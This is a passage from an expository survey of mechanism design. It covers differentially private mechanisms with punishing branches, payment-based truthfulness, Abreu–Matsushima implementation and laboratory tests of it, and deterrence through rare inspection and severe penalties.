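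Nissim and colleagues show that without the noise, the planner can have to run the commitment mechanism most of the time to deter lies. Take 100 buyers who all value some software at 1.2, and a seller who thinks that each might value it at only 0.005 and considers charging either 0.005 or 1. If everybody reports the low value, the price is 0.005 and each buyer gains 1.195. A single honest report would make a price of 1 more profitable, because one sale at 1 brings in more than 100 sales at 0.005. The honest buyer's gain would drop to 0.2. A buyer who lies therefore gains 0.995 when the most profitable price is chosen and loses 0.1 when the commitment mechanism runs, so the planner would have to run that mechanism 91 per cent of the time.

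### Choosing the noise and the mixing rate together

The best compromise between noise and punishment follows from adding up the two losses. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the commitment mechanism lowers the expected score by at most q, which is at most ε|S|/γ. The total loss is therefore at most

ε|S|/γ + 2d ln|S| / (nε).

The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

ε = √(2dγ ln|S| / (n|S|)), with q close to √(2d|S| ln|S| / (γn)).

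The total loss is then at most twice this value of q, which gives the square-root rate mentioned earlier. If the score is the average payoff, the bound on the loss summed over everybody still grows as √n.

Roth's 2011 lecture derives the same square-root rate from a simpler condition, q = 2ε|S|/γ. This formula can give a q above 1 when the population is small, so the lecture's mechanism exists only if n is large enough. The exact threshold is always below 1, but in a small population q may still be 80 or 90 per cent, which is too high to be useful.

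### Two facilities on a line of eleven points

Suppose a town lies along a line with eleven possible addresses, at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A planner wants to place two schools to minimise the average distance from home to the nearest school, and asks everyone for an address. There are 11 × 11 = 121 ways to place the schools. If one school stands at a liar's real home and the other at the reported one, the liar has to travel the distance between them, which is at least 0.1. So γ is 0.1, and in the commitment mechanism a lie increases the liar's expected travel distance by at least 0.1/121, or about 0.0008.

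That deterrent is so small that if ε is 0.001, q has to be 0.121/0.221, or about 55 per cent, and the planner places the schools at random more often than not. If ε is 0.00001, q falls to 1.2 per cent, but the bound on the loss from noise is then 2 ln 121 / (nε), or about 960,000/n, so the town needs 96 million people to keep that bound to 0.01. With the best balance of ε and q, the total loss is at most 0.1 once the town has 4.6 million residents. Nissim and colleagues' published theorem has larger constants and would require about 65 million for the same guarantee.

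A planner could also ignore the reports and build the schools at 0.2 and 0.8. Nobody would then live more than 0.3 from a school, and nobody would have a reason to lie. The lottery's guarantee is better than 0.3 only when the town has more than about 516,000 residents.

Most of the 121 placements are of little use against most lies. Nissim and colleagues improve the branch by drawing only from the ten placements that put the schools at neighbouring addresses. Someone who lives at 0.3 but reports 0.6 is sent to the farther school if the schools are at 0.3 and 0.4, at 0.4 and 0.5, or at 0.5 and 0.6, and each time travels 0.1 farther than necessary. Even the smallest lie has this effect at one of the ten placements, so it adds 0.01 to the distance on average, twelve times the earlier bound.

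The gain from lying also depends on the size of the lie. Nissim and colleagues observe that moving one reported address by a distance x changes the average distance to a school by at most x/n. With this smaller change, the argument for the exponential mechanism limits the gain to εx. In the branch with neighbouring schools, the liar loses 0.1x. The condition therefore becomes q/(1 − q) ≥ 10ε for lies of every size, which reduces the necessary q by roughly another factor of ten.

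| Punishing branch | q if ε = 0.001 | q if ε = 0.00001 | Residents needed for a total loss of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 121 placements | 55% | 1.2% | 4.6 million |
| Ten neighbouring pairs | 9.1% | 0.1% | 380,000 |
| Ten neighbouring pairs, with the gain limited to εx | 1.0% | 0.01% | 38,000 |

The saving is greater with more schools. Five schools on the same line have 161,051 possible placements, and if the planner draws from all of them, an ε of 0.00001 requires a q of 94 per cent. Roth pointed out in a 2014 lecture that the planner needs only placements that use two addresses, one for each possible pair of a true and a false home. On a line with m steps there are about m² of these, which brings q down to about 1 per cent. Nissim and colleagues' neighbouring pairs, with one school at one address and the other four at the next, bring it down to 0.1 per cent. Putting four schools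 on one site would serve a town badly, but the planner would run this branch only once in a thousand times.

### Market segmentation

Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, who invented the construction, later applied it to advertising in *Segmentation, Incentives and Privacy* (2017). In their model, a firm collects data on N consumers, designs K versions of an advertisement, and shows each consumer the version closest to their data. Consumers can distort their data, for example by blocking cookies or lying on a registration form. They prefer advertisements that suit them, and the firm wants clicks, which are more likely when the advertisement suits the consumer.

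Even here, where the firm and consumers want much the same thing, noise alone is not enough. Suppose the firm must choose one version of its product on a scale from 0 to 1. Half of the consumers prefer 0 and half prefer 0.5, and dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance. The best compromise is 0.25. But if the consumers at 0.5 all claim to be at 1, the firm aims for the middle of the reports, which is 0.5. Each of these consumers gains almost nothing from their own lie, but together the lies move the firm's target from 0.25 to 0.5. This is an equilibrium under the exponential mechanism, and average dissatisfaction is 1/8 instead of 1/16 however many consumers there are.

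The firm therefore needs a punishing branch that deters lies of every size, because the data can take any value. In this branch, the firm picks one attribute, such as age, at random and designs two versions that differ only in that attribute. If the two versions are much closer together than the consumer's real and reported data, the consumer loses little by seeing the wrong one. If they are much further apart, the lie will often make no difference to which one the consumer sees. The firm doesn't know how large the lies are, so it also draws the distance between the versions at random, from a list in which each distance is half the one before. For any lie above a minimum size, some distance on the list will be about right.

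As with facilities on a continuous line, the smallest lies survive. Nissim and colleagues set ε = N^(−2/3) and use a list of m̄ distances, where m̄ is the base-2 logarithm of N^(1/3)/ln N, rounded up. The mixing rate is

q = 32B²I²ε m̄ 2^m̄,

where I is the number of attributes and B measures how sensitive clicks and consumers' satisfaction are to a poor fit. Any lie of at least 2^(1 − m̄) is then worse than the truth, and the loss in clicks per consumer is at most of order ln N / N^(1/3).

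With one attribute, B equal to 1 and a million consumers, these settings give a q of 7.7 per cent and rule out only lies larger than a quarter of the scale. With a billion consumers, q is 1.2 per cent and the lies not ruled out are smaller than about 3 per cent of the scale. If the firm records ten attributes, q is a hundred times larger. Even with a billion consumers the formula then gives 123 per cent, so the theorem doesn't apply, because it covers only populations large enough for q to be below 1. For a firm with realistic data, the theorem is evidence that a solution exists in principle, but the firm would need a branch suited to its own data to get a usable q.

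The firm can prepare both sets of advertisements and toss a separate coin for each consumer instead of one coin for everybody, a refinement that is useful well beyond advertising. Every consumer faces the same odds as before, so the incentives do not change, but the firm no longer risks showing badly chosen advertisements to its whole market at once. It does have to produce two extra versions of the advertisement. A town would have to build two more schools to do the same.

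### Objections to the construction

The planner must have the power to hold people to their reports. Nissim and colleagues reply that such powers are common. A winning bidder has to pay, and a taxpayer cannot withdraw after seeing the bill. Roth gives the example of a city that lets each resident use only the school nearest the reported address. This answer works well for schools and sales if people cannot trade afterwards. If two families gave false addresses and can swap their school places, the lies may do them no harm. The answer fails for elections because voters get the same president whatever they reported. The planner then has no reaction to restrict, so γ is 0 and no q below 1 will deter a lie.

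The planner must also know γ, or at least a safe lower bound on it, and γ depends partly on how finely the planner divides the outcomes. Suppose a seller chooses among prices spaced 1/m apart. Then γ is 1/m and there are about m outcomes, so |S|/γ is about m² and the loss from noise and mixing is of order m/√n, ignoring logarithms. A coarser grid reduces this loss but may miss the best price. Pai and Roth note that rounding the best price down to the grid loses at most one step per buyer, here 1/m. The total loss is smallest when m is of order n^(1/4), which makes the loss of order n^(−1/4). Nissim and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier pricing method, designed for buyers who know their own values, has a loss of order n^(−1/2) and needs no grid. For a million buyers, the two losses are about 0.03 and 0.001, ignoring constants, so a designer should not use the general construction where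 a specialised one exists.

Some goals are too sensitive to single reports for any amount of noise to help. If every bidder for a painting values it at 0 and one of them changes to 1, the highest revenue a seller could earn jumps from 0 to 1. Nissim and colleagues argue that such cases are unusual. When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one bidder typically changes the highest revenue by order 1/n. They suggest that noise adjusted to the data might exploit this, but leave it to future work. The bound on the loss from noise is also not useful when the number of outcomes is very large. There are so many ways to assign n people to n jobs that ln|S| is roughly n ln n, and the bound then grows with the population instead of shrinking.

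Drawing from the exponential mechanism is difficult in practice. Nissim and colleagues acknowledge in their segmentation paper that the computation is demanding, and that the usual shortcut, a random search that gradually approaches the right probabilities, never reaches them exactly in finite time. A planner who uses this shortcut has to raise q to cover the additional error. Nissim and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may find the scheme hard to understand. This matters because someone who doesn't understand that lying would leave them worse off has no reason to be deterred.

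Huang and Kannan object that the construction gives up the privacy the noise provided. Nissim and colleagues disagree in the case of segmentation. The firm's choice of advertisements remains private, because the punishing branch ignores the data when it selects them. But the version the firm shows a consumer reveals something about that consumer's report, so the privacy guarantee holds only if outsiders can't see which version each consumer gets.

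### Payments instead of a punishing branch

If the planner can charge people, and wants to maximise their total value, no punishing branch is necessary. Huang and Kannan keep the exponential mechanism and add a payment that makes it exactly truthful. Let V(r) be the total value that everyone except one participant reports for outcome r, and let H be the entropy of the lottery that the planner ends up using. The participant pays

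(2/ε) ln Σ exp(εV(r)/2) − E[V(r)] − (2/ε)H,

where the sum runs over all outcomes and E is the average over the lottery. The first term doesn't depend on the participant's own report. Subtracting the payment from her expected value leaves, apart from this fixed term, the expected total value of everybody plus 2/ε times the entropy. The exponential mechanism chooses the lottery that maximises exactly this quantity for the values reported. If she tells the truth, it maximises her own payoff, and a lie could only make it maximise something else.

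This example uses ε = 2, which is far too large for privacy but makes the differences easy to see. A town is deciding whether to build a park that is worth 0.5 to Anna and nothing to anyone else. If she reports 0.5, the town builds it with probability 62 per cent, she pays 0.030, and her expected net gain is 0.281. If she reports 1, the probability rises to 73 per cent, but her payment rises to 0.111 and her expected net gain falls to 0.255. Without payments, exaggerating would have raised her expected gain from 0.311 to 0.366.

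Because the mechanism is truthful at any ε, the planner no longer has to reduce ε as the population grows. In the town with two schools, an ε of 1 limits the total loss to 2 ln 121, or 9.6, which is 0.01 per person in a town of 960. Without payments, even the best of the three punishing branches needed 38,000 residents to limit the loss to 0.1 per person. If privacy doesn't matter, the planner can reduce the loss further by letting ε grow without limit. The scheme then becomes the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which the planner always picks the best outcome and charges people for the harm their presence does to others.

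The method does not extend to goals such as revenue, and it cannot be used where payments are unacceptable, as in the allocation of donated organs. Participants gain on average but can lose on a particular draw. For example, Anna pays 0.030 even when the town does not build the park. Her payment also depends on other people's reports, so it can reveal them. Huang and Kannan protect the payments by adding noise whose typical size is of order 1/ε. When ε is 0.01, the noise is typically on the order of a hundred times the most that anybody can value an outcome.

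### Letting the mechanism find the profitable lie

When the goal is revenue, a designer can use the conversions by Cai and colleagues. The designer draws random types from the distribution of a bidder's types, adds her reported type to form one list, and draws a second list from the same distribution. For every pair, the designer calculates how much a bidder whose true type is on the first list would gain on average by reporting the type on the second. The designer then matches the lists to maximize the total gain and enters the bidder in the original auction under the type matched with hers. If a false report would have helped her, the matching can select it for her, with suitable prices for the more attractive matches, so she has no reason to misreport.

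But the designer has to estimate these average gains from samples, and even a tiny error can make the new mechanism manipulable. Cai and colleagues give an example with two matches that have the same small positive average gain, one certain and the other highly variable. A designer who relies on samples will sometimes mistake the variable gain for a loss and reject that match. Two matches that should be treated alike then get different results, and no set of prices can restore exact truthfulness. Cai and colleagues build on a technique that uses samples to draw a matching with exactly the right probabilities, without estimating the averages.

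If bidders can always decline to take part, one new method lowers revenue by at most order k√ε for k bidders. If the designer knows the full distribution of types and each bidder has at most m of them, another new method lowers revenue by at most order kmε, and bidders need not have the right to decline. With ten bidders, twenty types each and an ε of 0.0001, these bounds are 0.1 and 0.02 before constants. The running time of earlier conversions could grow with the number of combinations of types, about 10 trillion in this example. The running time of the new methods grows only polynomially in quantities such as the number of bidders, the number of types and 1/ε. With either method, the designer needs no power over what people do afterwards.

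Any method of achieving exact truthfulness costs the seller some revenue. *Mechanism Design under Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balseiro, Besbes and Castro, 2021) calculates how much more a seller with one item and one buyer could earn if the buyer accepted any payoff within ε of the best possible. If revenue falls off smoothly on both sides of the best price, the extra revenue is of order ε^(2/3), or about 0.01 for an ε of 0.001. The seller needs a lottery to earn this much, because without randomness the extra revenue is only of order ε. But the calculation assumes that a buyer with several nearly optimal reports will pick the one the seller prefers, which a buyer who takes every gain, however small, will not do.

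## Dividing a decision into small parts and fining the first deviator

A truthful mechanism can still fail if honesty benefits a participant only when the others are honest too. Suppose three villages all know whether a bridge is safe, and a planner asks each one and follows the majority. If all three lie, no village can change the decision by telling the truth on its own, so lying together is an equilibrium even if every village dislikes the result.

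A social choice function assigns an intended outcome to every possible state of affairs. A mechanism fully implements it if every equilibrium leads to the intended outcome, which excludes cases like the bridge. Most work on this problem assumes that the players know one another's preferences but the planner does not. Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, found a way to achieve full implementation with very small fines. Their planner divides the decision into many parts, each worth less than the fine, and fines the first player to depart from the truth.

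### Accepting a small probability of the wrong outcome

Eric Maskin showed that a mechanism can fully implement a social choice function in Nash equilibrium only if the function satisfies a condition called Maskin monotonicity. If the function prescribes x in one state and something else in another, there must be some alternative that some player strictly prefers to x in the second state but not in the first, so that this player has a reason to object to x exactly when x is wrong.

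Many reasonable rules fail this test. Suppose a town should build a park if Clara prefers a library to a pool, and a road if she prefers the pool. She likes the park best either way, and everyone else's preferences are the same in both cases. If she prefers the pool but everybody pretends that she prefers the library, the town builds the park and nobody objects.

The planner can solve the problem by choosing at random, building the park with probability 98 per cent and the library and the pool with probability 1 per cent each. Clara would then agree to move the library's 1 per cent to the pool if she prefers the pool to the library, and refuse if she prefers the library. Offering her this exchange gives her a reason to object exactly when the park is the wrong choice.

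Virtual implementation means full implementation of a rule that differs from the intended one with as small a probability as the planner likes. *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjöström, 2002) describes a theorem proved around 1990 by Matsushima and by Abreu and Sen. With three or more players and finitely many alternatives, a planner can virtually implement in Nash equilibrium any rule that depends only on the players' preferences. This holds if the players maximise expected utility and none of them is indifferent between all the alternatives.

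Many mechanisms in this literature use an integer game to rule out bad equilibria. In this game, whoever names the highest number chooses the outcome. A player can always name a higher number, so the game has no equilibrium if the players want different outcomes, and critics doubt that a planner can learn anything from it about behaviour. Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism is finite and does not use an integer game.

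### How the mechanism works

In one version, for three or more players, each player sends a single sealed message in which she reports her own type once and then announces the whole state T times. The planner usually picks a number from 1 to T at random, say 40, and reads every player's 40th announcement. If all the players, or all but one, announced the same state, the planner carries out the outcome intended for that state. Otherwise the planner carries out a fixed default.

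With a small probability q, the planner instead picks one player at random and chooses the outcome from a menu, using only the type she reported. Each type does best on this menu by reporting honestly. A player who lies gets an option she likes less, as the software buyers could when the planner held them to their reports.

The planner uses the state described by the combined type reports as a reference. The first player whose announcements depart from it pays a fine F, and if several players first depart at the same place, each pays F. Players also pay a much smaller fine for every wrong announcement, which serves only to break ties.

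The planner uses each of the n players' type reports with probability q/n. If a player's report is used, lying lowers her payoff by at least L. Lying can benefit her only by changing the fines she pays, and that gain is at most slightly more than F. If F is sufficiently below qL/n, she does better by reporting her own type truthfully, whatever the others do, so the reference is truthful.

Players who understand this know that the planner will compare their first announcement with the truth. If a player lies in it and somebody else does too, her lie can change the outcome only if the planner draws that announcement, so her expected gain is at most B/T, where B is the gap between her highest and lowest possible payoffs. If she told the truth instead, the other liar would be the first deviator and she would save F. If nobody else lies there, her lie doesn't change the outcome and she pays the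 tie-breaking fine. So if F exceeds B/T, honesty in the first announcement is better in both cases. Once the players are sure that nobody will lie in the first announcement, the same argument applies to the second, and then to each of the rest.

Game theorists call this procedure iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies. It requires a fine between B/T and qL/n, which exists for any positive q if T is greater than nB/(qL). With three players, B = 1, L = 0.3 and q = 1 per cent, the planner needs slightly more than 1,000 announcements and a fine of about 0.001. Halving q doubles the number of announcements and halves the fine.

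In the general inequality, a larger gain from deviating requires a larger q. Abreu and Matsushima's planner can choose q first, because dividing the decision into more parts shrinks the gain. The liar pays a small fine for certain, but receives the benefit of a lie only with probability 1/T. A smaller q requires more announcements, and each one adds a step to the players' reasoning.

### The two theorems

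Abreu and Matsushima's 1992 theorem covers any social choice function with three or more players, under very weak restrictions on preferences. Different types of a player must rank lotteries differently, and no player may be indifferent between all the alternatives. The theorem doesn't require money, because the planner can fine a player by moving a little probability to an alternative the player likes less. The implementation is only virtual, because the planner sometimes has to run the menu.

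Abreu and Matsushima (1994) removed even this small probability of a wrong outcome in *Exact Implementation*. If the planner can randomise and impose arbitrarily small fines on three or more players, a finite mechanism can implement any social choice function exactly. But the argument has to eliminate weakly dominated strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. A player who is sure that the cases where such a strategy does worse won't arise loses nothing by using it. Matsushima (2015) acknowledges in *Implementation, Verification, and Detection* that mechanisms of this kind can still have Nash equilibria with the wrong outcome.

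Matsushima's own alternative establishes the reference with facts that become public after the decision. In one of his examples, a public number and each player's private number are all 1, 2 or 3, and neighbouring numbers always differ. Player 1's number is next to the public number, which she doesn't know when she reports. If her number is 1 and she reports 2, the public number may also be 2, which proves that she lied. An honest report can never match it. Once player 1 is honest, her report can expose a lie by player 2 in the same way, and so on along the line. This works without the menu, but it adds a second chain of reasoning to the one about announcements.

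Matsushima shows that the method doesn't depend on expected utility, as critics had suspected it did. Each announcement changes the final lottery only slightly, and even a player with unusual attitudes to risk values such small changes in probability almost in proportion to their size.

### Red and blue

Glazer and Rosenthal (1992), in *A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms*, doubted that people would follow the chain of reasoning to its end. They illustrated their doubt with a game in which two players each choose red or blue:

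| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 480, 480 | 0, 0 |
| Blue | 0, 0 | 240, 240 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to choose red, and also for both to choose blue, but both do better with red. Red is also the safer choice for a player who is unsure what the other will do. In a preliminary test by Sefton and Yavaş (1996), in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, 12 pairs played the game once, and 22 of the 24 players chose red.

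Now suppose a planner wants both players to choose blue. Each player submits a sequence of T choices. The planner matches the two sequences place by place and pays 1/T of the amounts in the table for each pair of choices. Whoever chooses red earliest in the sequence pays a fine F, and both pay it if they first choose red at the same place. The planner knows the reference should be all blue, so nobody has to report a type.

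If the other player starts with red, starting with blue gives up 480/T but avoids the fine. If the other player starts with blue, starting with blue earns an extra 240/T and cannot increase the fine. Starting with red is therefore strictly dominated if F is greater than 480/T. Once both players can assume a blue start, the same reasoning applies to the second choice. After T rounds of elimination, only all-blue sequences remain, so in theory nobody pays the fine. With a single choice the fine would have to exceed 480, but with 100 choices it only has to exceed 4.8.

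With 100 choices and a fine of 5, two players who choose red throughout earn 475 each after the fine. Either could switch the first choice to blue, giving up 4.8 to avoid the fine, and gain 0.2. A hundred such steps take them from 475 each to 240. Glazer and Rosenthal suspected that players "would abandon the logic of iterated dominance in favor of the focal point".

Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal*, answered that conventional decision theory accepts this kind of reasoning. Players in their mechanism all move at once, so it avoids the well-known paradoxes about what players should believe after seeing a move that no rational opponent would make. They also argued that a planner could explain to players how the mechanism works. According to Sefton and Yavaş, neither side had evidence about how people would behave, and Abreu and Matsushima appealed to a "gut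 instinct" that the mechanism would not do badly.

### What players did

Sefton and Yavaş tested the mechanism at Pennsylvania State University in 1993 and 1994. Each of their two experiments had 90 subjects in three groups of 30, which played with 4, 8 and 12 parts respectively. Subjects played one practice round and 14 rounds for money, against a new anonymous opponent each time.

The first experiment used the red and blue game with a fine of 90. Sefton and Yavaş kept the fine low enough that red would have remained the safer choice in an undivided game, so that any success would come from the division into parts. In the second experiment, both players would do better if both chose blue, but red was the safer choice, and earlier experiments had found that people tend to end up choosing it. The planner therefore aimed to help the players reach the outcome they themselves preferred. The fine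 was 160, and the mechanism requires it to exceed 960/T.

| Parts | First game: fine needed | First game: all-blue sequences | Second game: fine needed | Second game: all-blue sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | over 120 | 29 of 30 in the last round | over 240 | 43% over 14 rounds |
| 8 | over 60 | few | over 120 | 11 of 30 in the first round, none in the last |
| 12 | over 40 | few | over 80 | 38% over 14 rounds |

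In the first game, blue prevailed only with 4 parts, where the fine of 90 is too small to guarantee blue in theory. With 8 and 12 parts, blue is the only outcome possible in theory, but only one sequence in thirty was all blue over the last seven rounds.

Nearly all the subjects started with blue, switched to red once, and stayed there. In the first game they switched after about three or four blue choices, whether the sequence had 4, 8 or 12 places. Sefton and Yavaş conclude that people carry out about four steps of the argument and then stop, which is enough to finish a sequence of four but leaves most of a longer sequence red.

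The payoffs help explain both results. With four parts, suppose a player has chosen blue three times and expects that her opponent has too. If the opponent's last choice is blue, she earns 60 from that part with blue and loses 90 with red. If it is red, she earns nothing with blue and 30 with red, after the fine that both players then pay. Blue is better unless she is more than five-sixths sure that the opponent will choose red. With twelve parts, two players who both switch after four blues earn 310 each, compared with 240 each if they always choose blue. Either could gain 50 by switching one place later than the other, but if everyone keeps doing this, they all end up worse off.

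In the second game, subjects chose more blues with 12 parts than with 8, both in number and as a share of the sequence, which is evidence against a fixed limit of four steps. Dividing the decision more finely seems to help when players want the planned outcome, and to help little when they would rather avoid it. Sefton and Yavaş point out that the same is probably true of explaining the mechanism. A planner could tell players of the second game that the fine will help them earn the most they can, but could not honestly say this about the first. An explanation also works only on players who believe that their opponents have understood it.

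In *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction* (Katok, Sefton and Yavas, 2002), subjects played the first game again with payoffs of 200 and 100, ten parts and a fine of 50, well above the 20 that the theory requires. None of the 43 pairs reached the predicted outcome in the first paid round, but 30 per cent did in the last of the 14. Sessions differed greatly, and over the last seven rounds the share was 59 per cent in one and zero in two others. Only 5 per cent of sequences began with the choice that would risk an immediate fine, so the subjects understood the first step, and with experience they took more of the later ones.

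Katok and colleagues also tested a version by Glazer and Perry, in which players choose in turn and see each other's choices, and the last deviator is fined instead of the first. Players can then reason backwards from the final choice, which Glazer and Perry expected to be easier. But over all paid rounds, 10 per cent of pairs reached the predicted outcome, against 15 per cent when players chose simultaneously, and the difference was not statistically significant.

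These experiments used students, small stakes and, in most sessions, an outcome the players had reason to resist. They still suggest that a planner should not count on the fine falling as 1/T. If people can be relied on for about four steps, the fine has to be roughly a quarter of the whole stake, 120 in the red and blue game, and dividing the decision further does not lower it. Keeping the same partners may help. Katok and colleagues report that Clark and Sefton had more success with the mechanism when the same two people played repeatedly, though both players in that game preferred the planned outcome.

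### Shorter chains and punishments that never run

Some mechanisms need far fewer steps. Those in *Virtual Implementation in Separable Bayesian Environments Using Simple Mechanisms* (Arya, Glover and Young, 1995) achieve virtual implementation in two rounds of elimination, even when players don't know one another's types. Their messages stay the same length as the probability of a wrong outcome shrinks, whereas Abreu and Matsushima's get longer. The mechanisms require preferences to satisfy certain separability conditions, so the objection still applies to some problems.

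*Maskin Meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2021) gives up some generality to avoid both the long chain and the small probability of a wrong outcome. It proves that, with lotteries and payments available, a finite mechanism can implement a social choice function exactly in Nash equilibrium if and only if the function satisfies Maskin monotonicity. The result holds even with only two players, and it includes equilibria in which players randomise. It doesn't cover rules like the one about Clara's park, which the 1994 theorem does. But Chen and colleagues point out that exact mechanisms that rely on weak dominance can fail if players have slight doubts about one another's information, and that requiring robustness to such doubts makes Maskin monotonicity necessary again.

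Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025), in *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, show how a similar mechanism uses challenges in a sale. The planner wants a price of 6 if the buyer's value and the seller's cost are both low, and 10 otherwise. Suppose the seller's cost is really 8, but both players claim that it is 2 and that the buyer's value is low. The seller would lose 2 at a price of 6, but can challenge the claim and sell half the quantity for 3 instead, which reduces the loss to 1. A seller whose cost was 2 would not challenge a true claim, because the ordinary sale would earn 4 and the challenge only 2.

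A challenge also triggers, with a small probability, the menu that rewards honest type reports. The planner runs this menu only after a challenge, and in equilibrium nobody challenges a claim, so compliers never face a punishing branch and nobody pays a fine. The threatened fines are large, though. A player whose claim is challenged pays more than twice the largest difference that the choice of outcome could make to anyone.

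Chen and colleagues prove that the threatened payments can be arbitrarily small if there are at least three players and the function satisfies Maskin monotonicity without the help of money. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (2021) achieves the same for players who can support their claims with evidence, by again dividing the decision. The first round uses the full set of fines but settles only a small part of the outcome, so the planner can scale the fines down in proportion. If that part is 1 per cent, a fine of 200 becomes 2. In later rounds, the planner fines the first player to depart from the first round's unanimous report.

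Players might also reach the intended outcome by trial and error instead of reasoning. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a buyer and a seller who play the same mechanism repeatedly and favour messages that would have earned them more in the past. Such learning leads to correlated equilibria, which include Nash equilibria but also allow players' choices to depend on a shared signal. Banerjee and colleagues therefore designed their mechanism so that every correlated equilibrium gives the intended outcome.

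Their simulated players settled on the truth after about 200 rounds. They typically took 2,500 or more with Chen and colleagues' mechanism, and about 5,000 with a variant that, like Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism, always runs the menu with a small probability. In that variant, the menu also kept generating payments after the players had learned to be honest. The simulated players needed many times the 14 paid rounds that Sefton and Yavaş's subjects played, even though they had only two possible types each, faced the same true state in every round, and could calculate exactly what each unused message would have earned.

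## Rare inspection with limited fines

Abreu and Matsushima's planner reads every announcement and so always knows whom to fine. A tax office cannot examine every return, and its inspectors miss some of the fraud in the returns they do examine. Let q be the probability of an inspection, ρ the probability that an inspection discovers a breach that has occurred, and F the fine. If breaking the rules gains g, deterrence requires

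qρF ≥ g.

Suppose that a person gains g = 10 from a breach and that an inspection detects a breach with probability ρ = 0.8. Inspecting 2.5 per cent of people is then enough to deter breaches if the fine is 500, but a fine of 100 requires inspecting 12.5 per cent. People cannot pay more than they own, and the law often sets a lower limit. If the largest possible fine is M, deterrence requires an inspection probability of at least g/(ρM). If M is 12, even inspecting everybody would fail, because the expected fine would be only 9.6, which is less than the gain.

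The limit on fines can matter even when the gain from lying is small. *Strategy-Proof Allocations with Punishment* (Han and Juarez, 2021) gives an example in which a planner distributes a resource through whichever intermediary reports that it can deliver the most per unit. The best intermediary can deliver 1.3 and its closest rival 1.2, so the best can report 1.21, still win and keep 0.09. An expected fine of 0.09 removes the gain. If the planner audits one report in 20 and audits always detect a lie, the fine has to be 1.8, which is more than the intermediary could deliver in total. If the intermediary can lose at most 1.3, the planner has to audit about 7 per cent of reports.

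### Severe penalties that almost never happen

If fines are unlimited, there is no minimum probability of inspection. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, argues that society should then punish very rarely and very severely, provided that offenders do not enjoy risk. Becker adds up the harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of the punishments. Suppose the police convict 10 per cent of offenders, who each pay 100. Convicting 1 per cent and charging 1,000 leaves the expected fine at 10, so risk-neutral offenders commit as many offences as before, but the police and courts cost less. By the same argument, convicting 0.1 per cent and charging 10,000 is better still, and so on without limit. The case is stronger if offenders are risk averse, because rarer, larger fines also deter more of them. Becker notes that English-speaking countries in the eighteenth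 and nineteenth centuries tended to catch few criminals and punish those few harshly.

The argument fails for people who like risk, such as the person in the earlier example, who has wealth of 100 and whose utility is the square of wealth. A 10 per cent chance of a fine of 12 deters this person from an offence that gains them 1, but a 1.2 per cent chance of a fine of 100 does not, although the expected fine is 1.2 in both cases.

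Judges have long believed that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and the studies that Becker cites support this. In the 1960s, Smigel and Ehrlich compared American states on seven felonies, including murder, robbery and car theft. Offences were lower in states with a higher probability of conviction and in states with harsher punishments. A 1 per cent difference in either the probability or the punishment generally went with a difference of less than 1 per cent in offences, and the probability usually had the larger effect. Becker concludes that offenders like risk, at least over the range of punishments in the data.

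This evidence is weak. Becker defines the probability of conviction as convictions divided by offences, so a state that records more of its crime will appear to have both more offences and less certain punishment. High crime may also overstretch the police and so lower the probability of conviction, rather than a low probability of conviction raising crime. Even if the pattern is real, offenders may give little thought to the last years of a long sentence. Comparisons among ordinary punishments are also a poor guide to how people would respond to a 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin.

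### Punishing only the worst results

An employer who cannot observe effort has to judge it from results, which also depend on luck. The ideal contract would pay a fixed wage for the right amount of effort, so that a risk-averse worker bears no risk. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, describes a case in which the employer can achieve this. Suppose the worker should supply 5 units of effort, and luck adds between 0 and 1 unit of output, with every amount equally likely. Output below 5 proves that the worker slacked. Someone who supplies 4.9 has a 10 per cent chance of falling below 5. If each unit of effort costs the worker 2, slacking by 0.1 saves 0.2, and a penalty of just over 2 deters it. A penalty of just over 10 deters any slacking, including doing no work at all, and workers who supply the full 5 units never pay it. Holmström (1979) had already observed that an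 employer can come arbitrarily close to the ideal contract whenever all slacking carries some risk of discovery.

Usually no result proves that a worker slacked, because bad luck can ruin a diligent worker's output too. *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees 1999, circulated since 1975) gives conditions under which the employer can still come arbitrarily close to the ideal by punishing only extremely bad results. Suppose that output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 1 if the worker is diligent and 0 if not. Slacking gains the worker 0.1 in utility. Let φ be the probability that a diligent worker's output falls below the threshold for punishment, and ρ the probability that a slacking worker's does. A penalty P deters slacking if (ρ − φ)P is at least 0.1.

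| Threshold | φ (diligent) | ρ (slacking) | Penalty needed | Diligent worker's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 4.7 | 0.0063 |
| −3 | 0.0032% | 0.13% | 76 | 0.0024 |
| −4 | 0.000029% | 0.0032% | 3,186 | 0.0009 |

With the smallest sufficient penalty, the diligent worker's expected loss is 0.1/(ρ/φ − 1). As the threshold falls from −2 to −4, the ratio ρ/φ rises from 17 to 110, and it has no upper limit. The employer can therefore make the loss as small as she likes, but only by making the penalty enormous.

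Becker's argument also needs unlimited penalties, because the fine has to double each time the probability of conviction halves. The employer's penalty roughly doubles each time ρ halves. If the worker's utility is the logarithm of income, it falls without limit as income approaches zero, so in theory the employer can impose any penalty. But a utility loss of 4.7 already leaves the worker with less than 1 per cent of a normal income, and a loss of 76 leaves a fraction of about 10⁻³³. *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (2025) notes that under these assumptions about utility and output, there is no cheapest contract unless something limits the worker's liability. Without a limit, a harsher and rarer punishment is always cheaper. If the worst possible penalty is 4.7, the employer cannot go beyond the first row of the table and has to pay about 0.6 per cent more in wages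 to compensate the worker for the risk.

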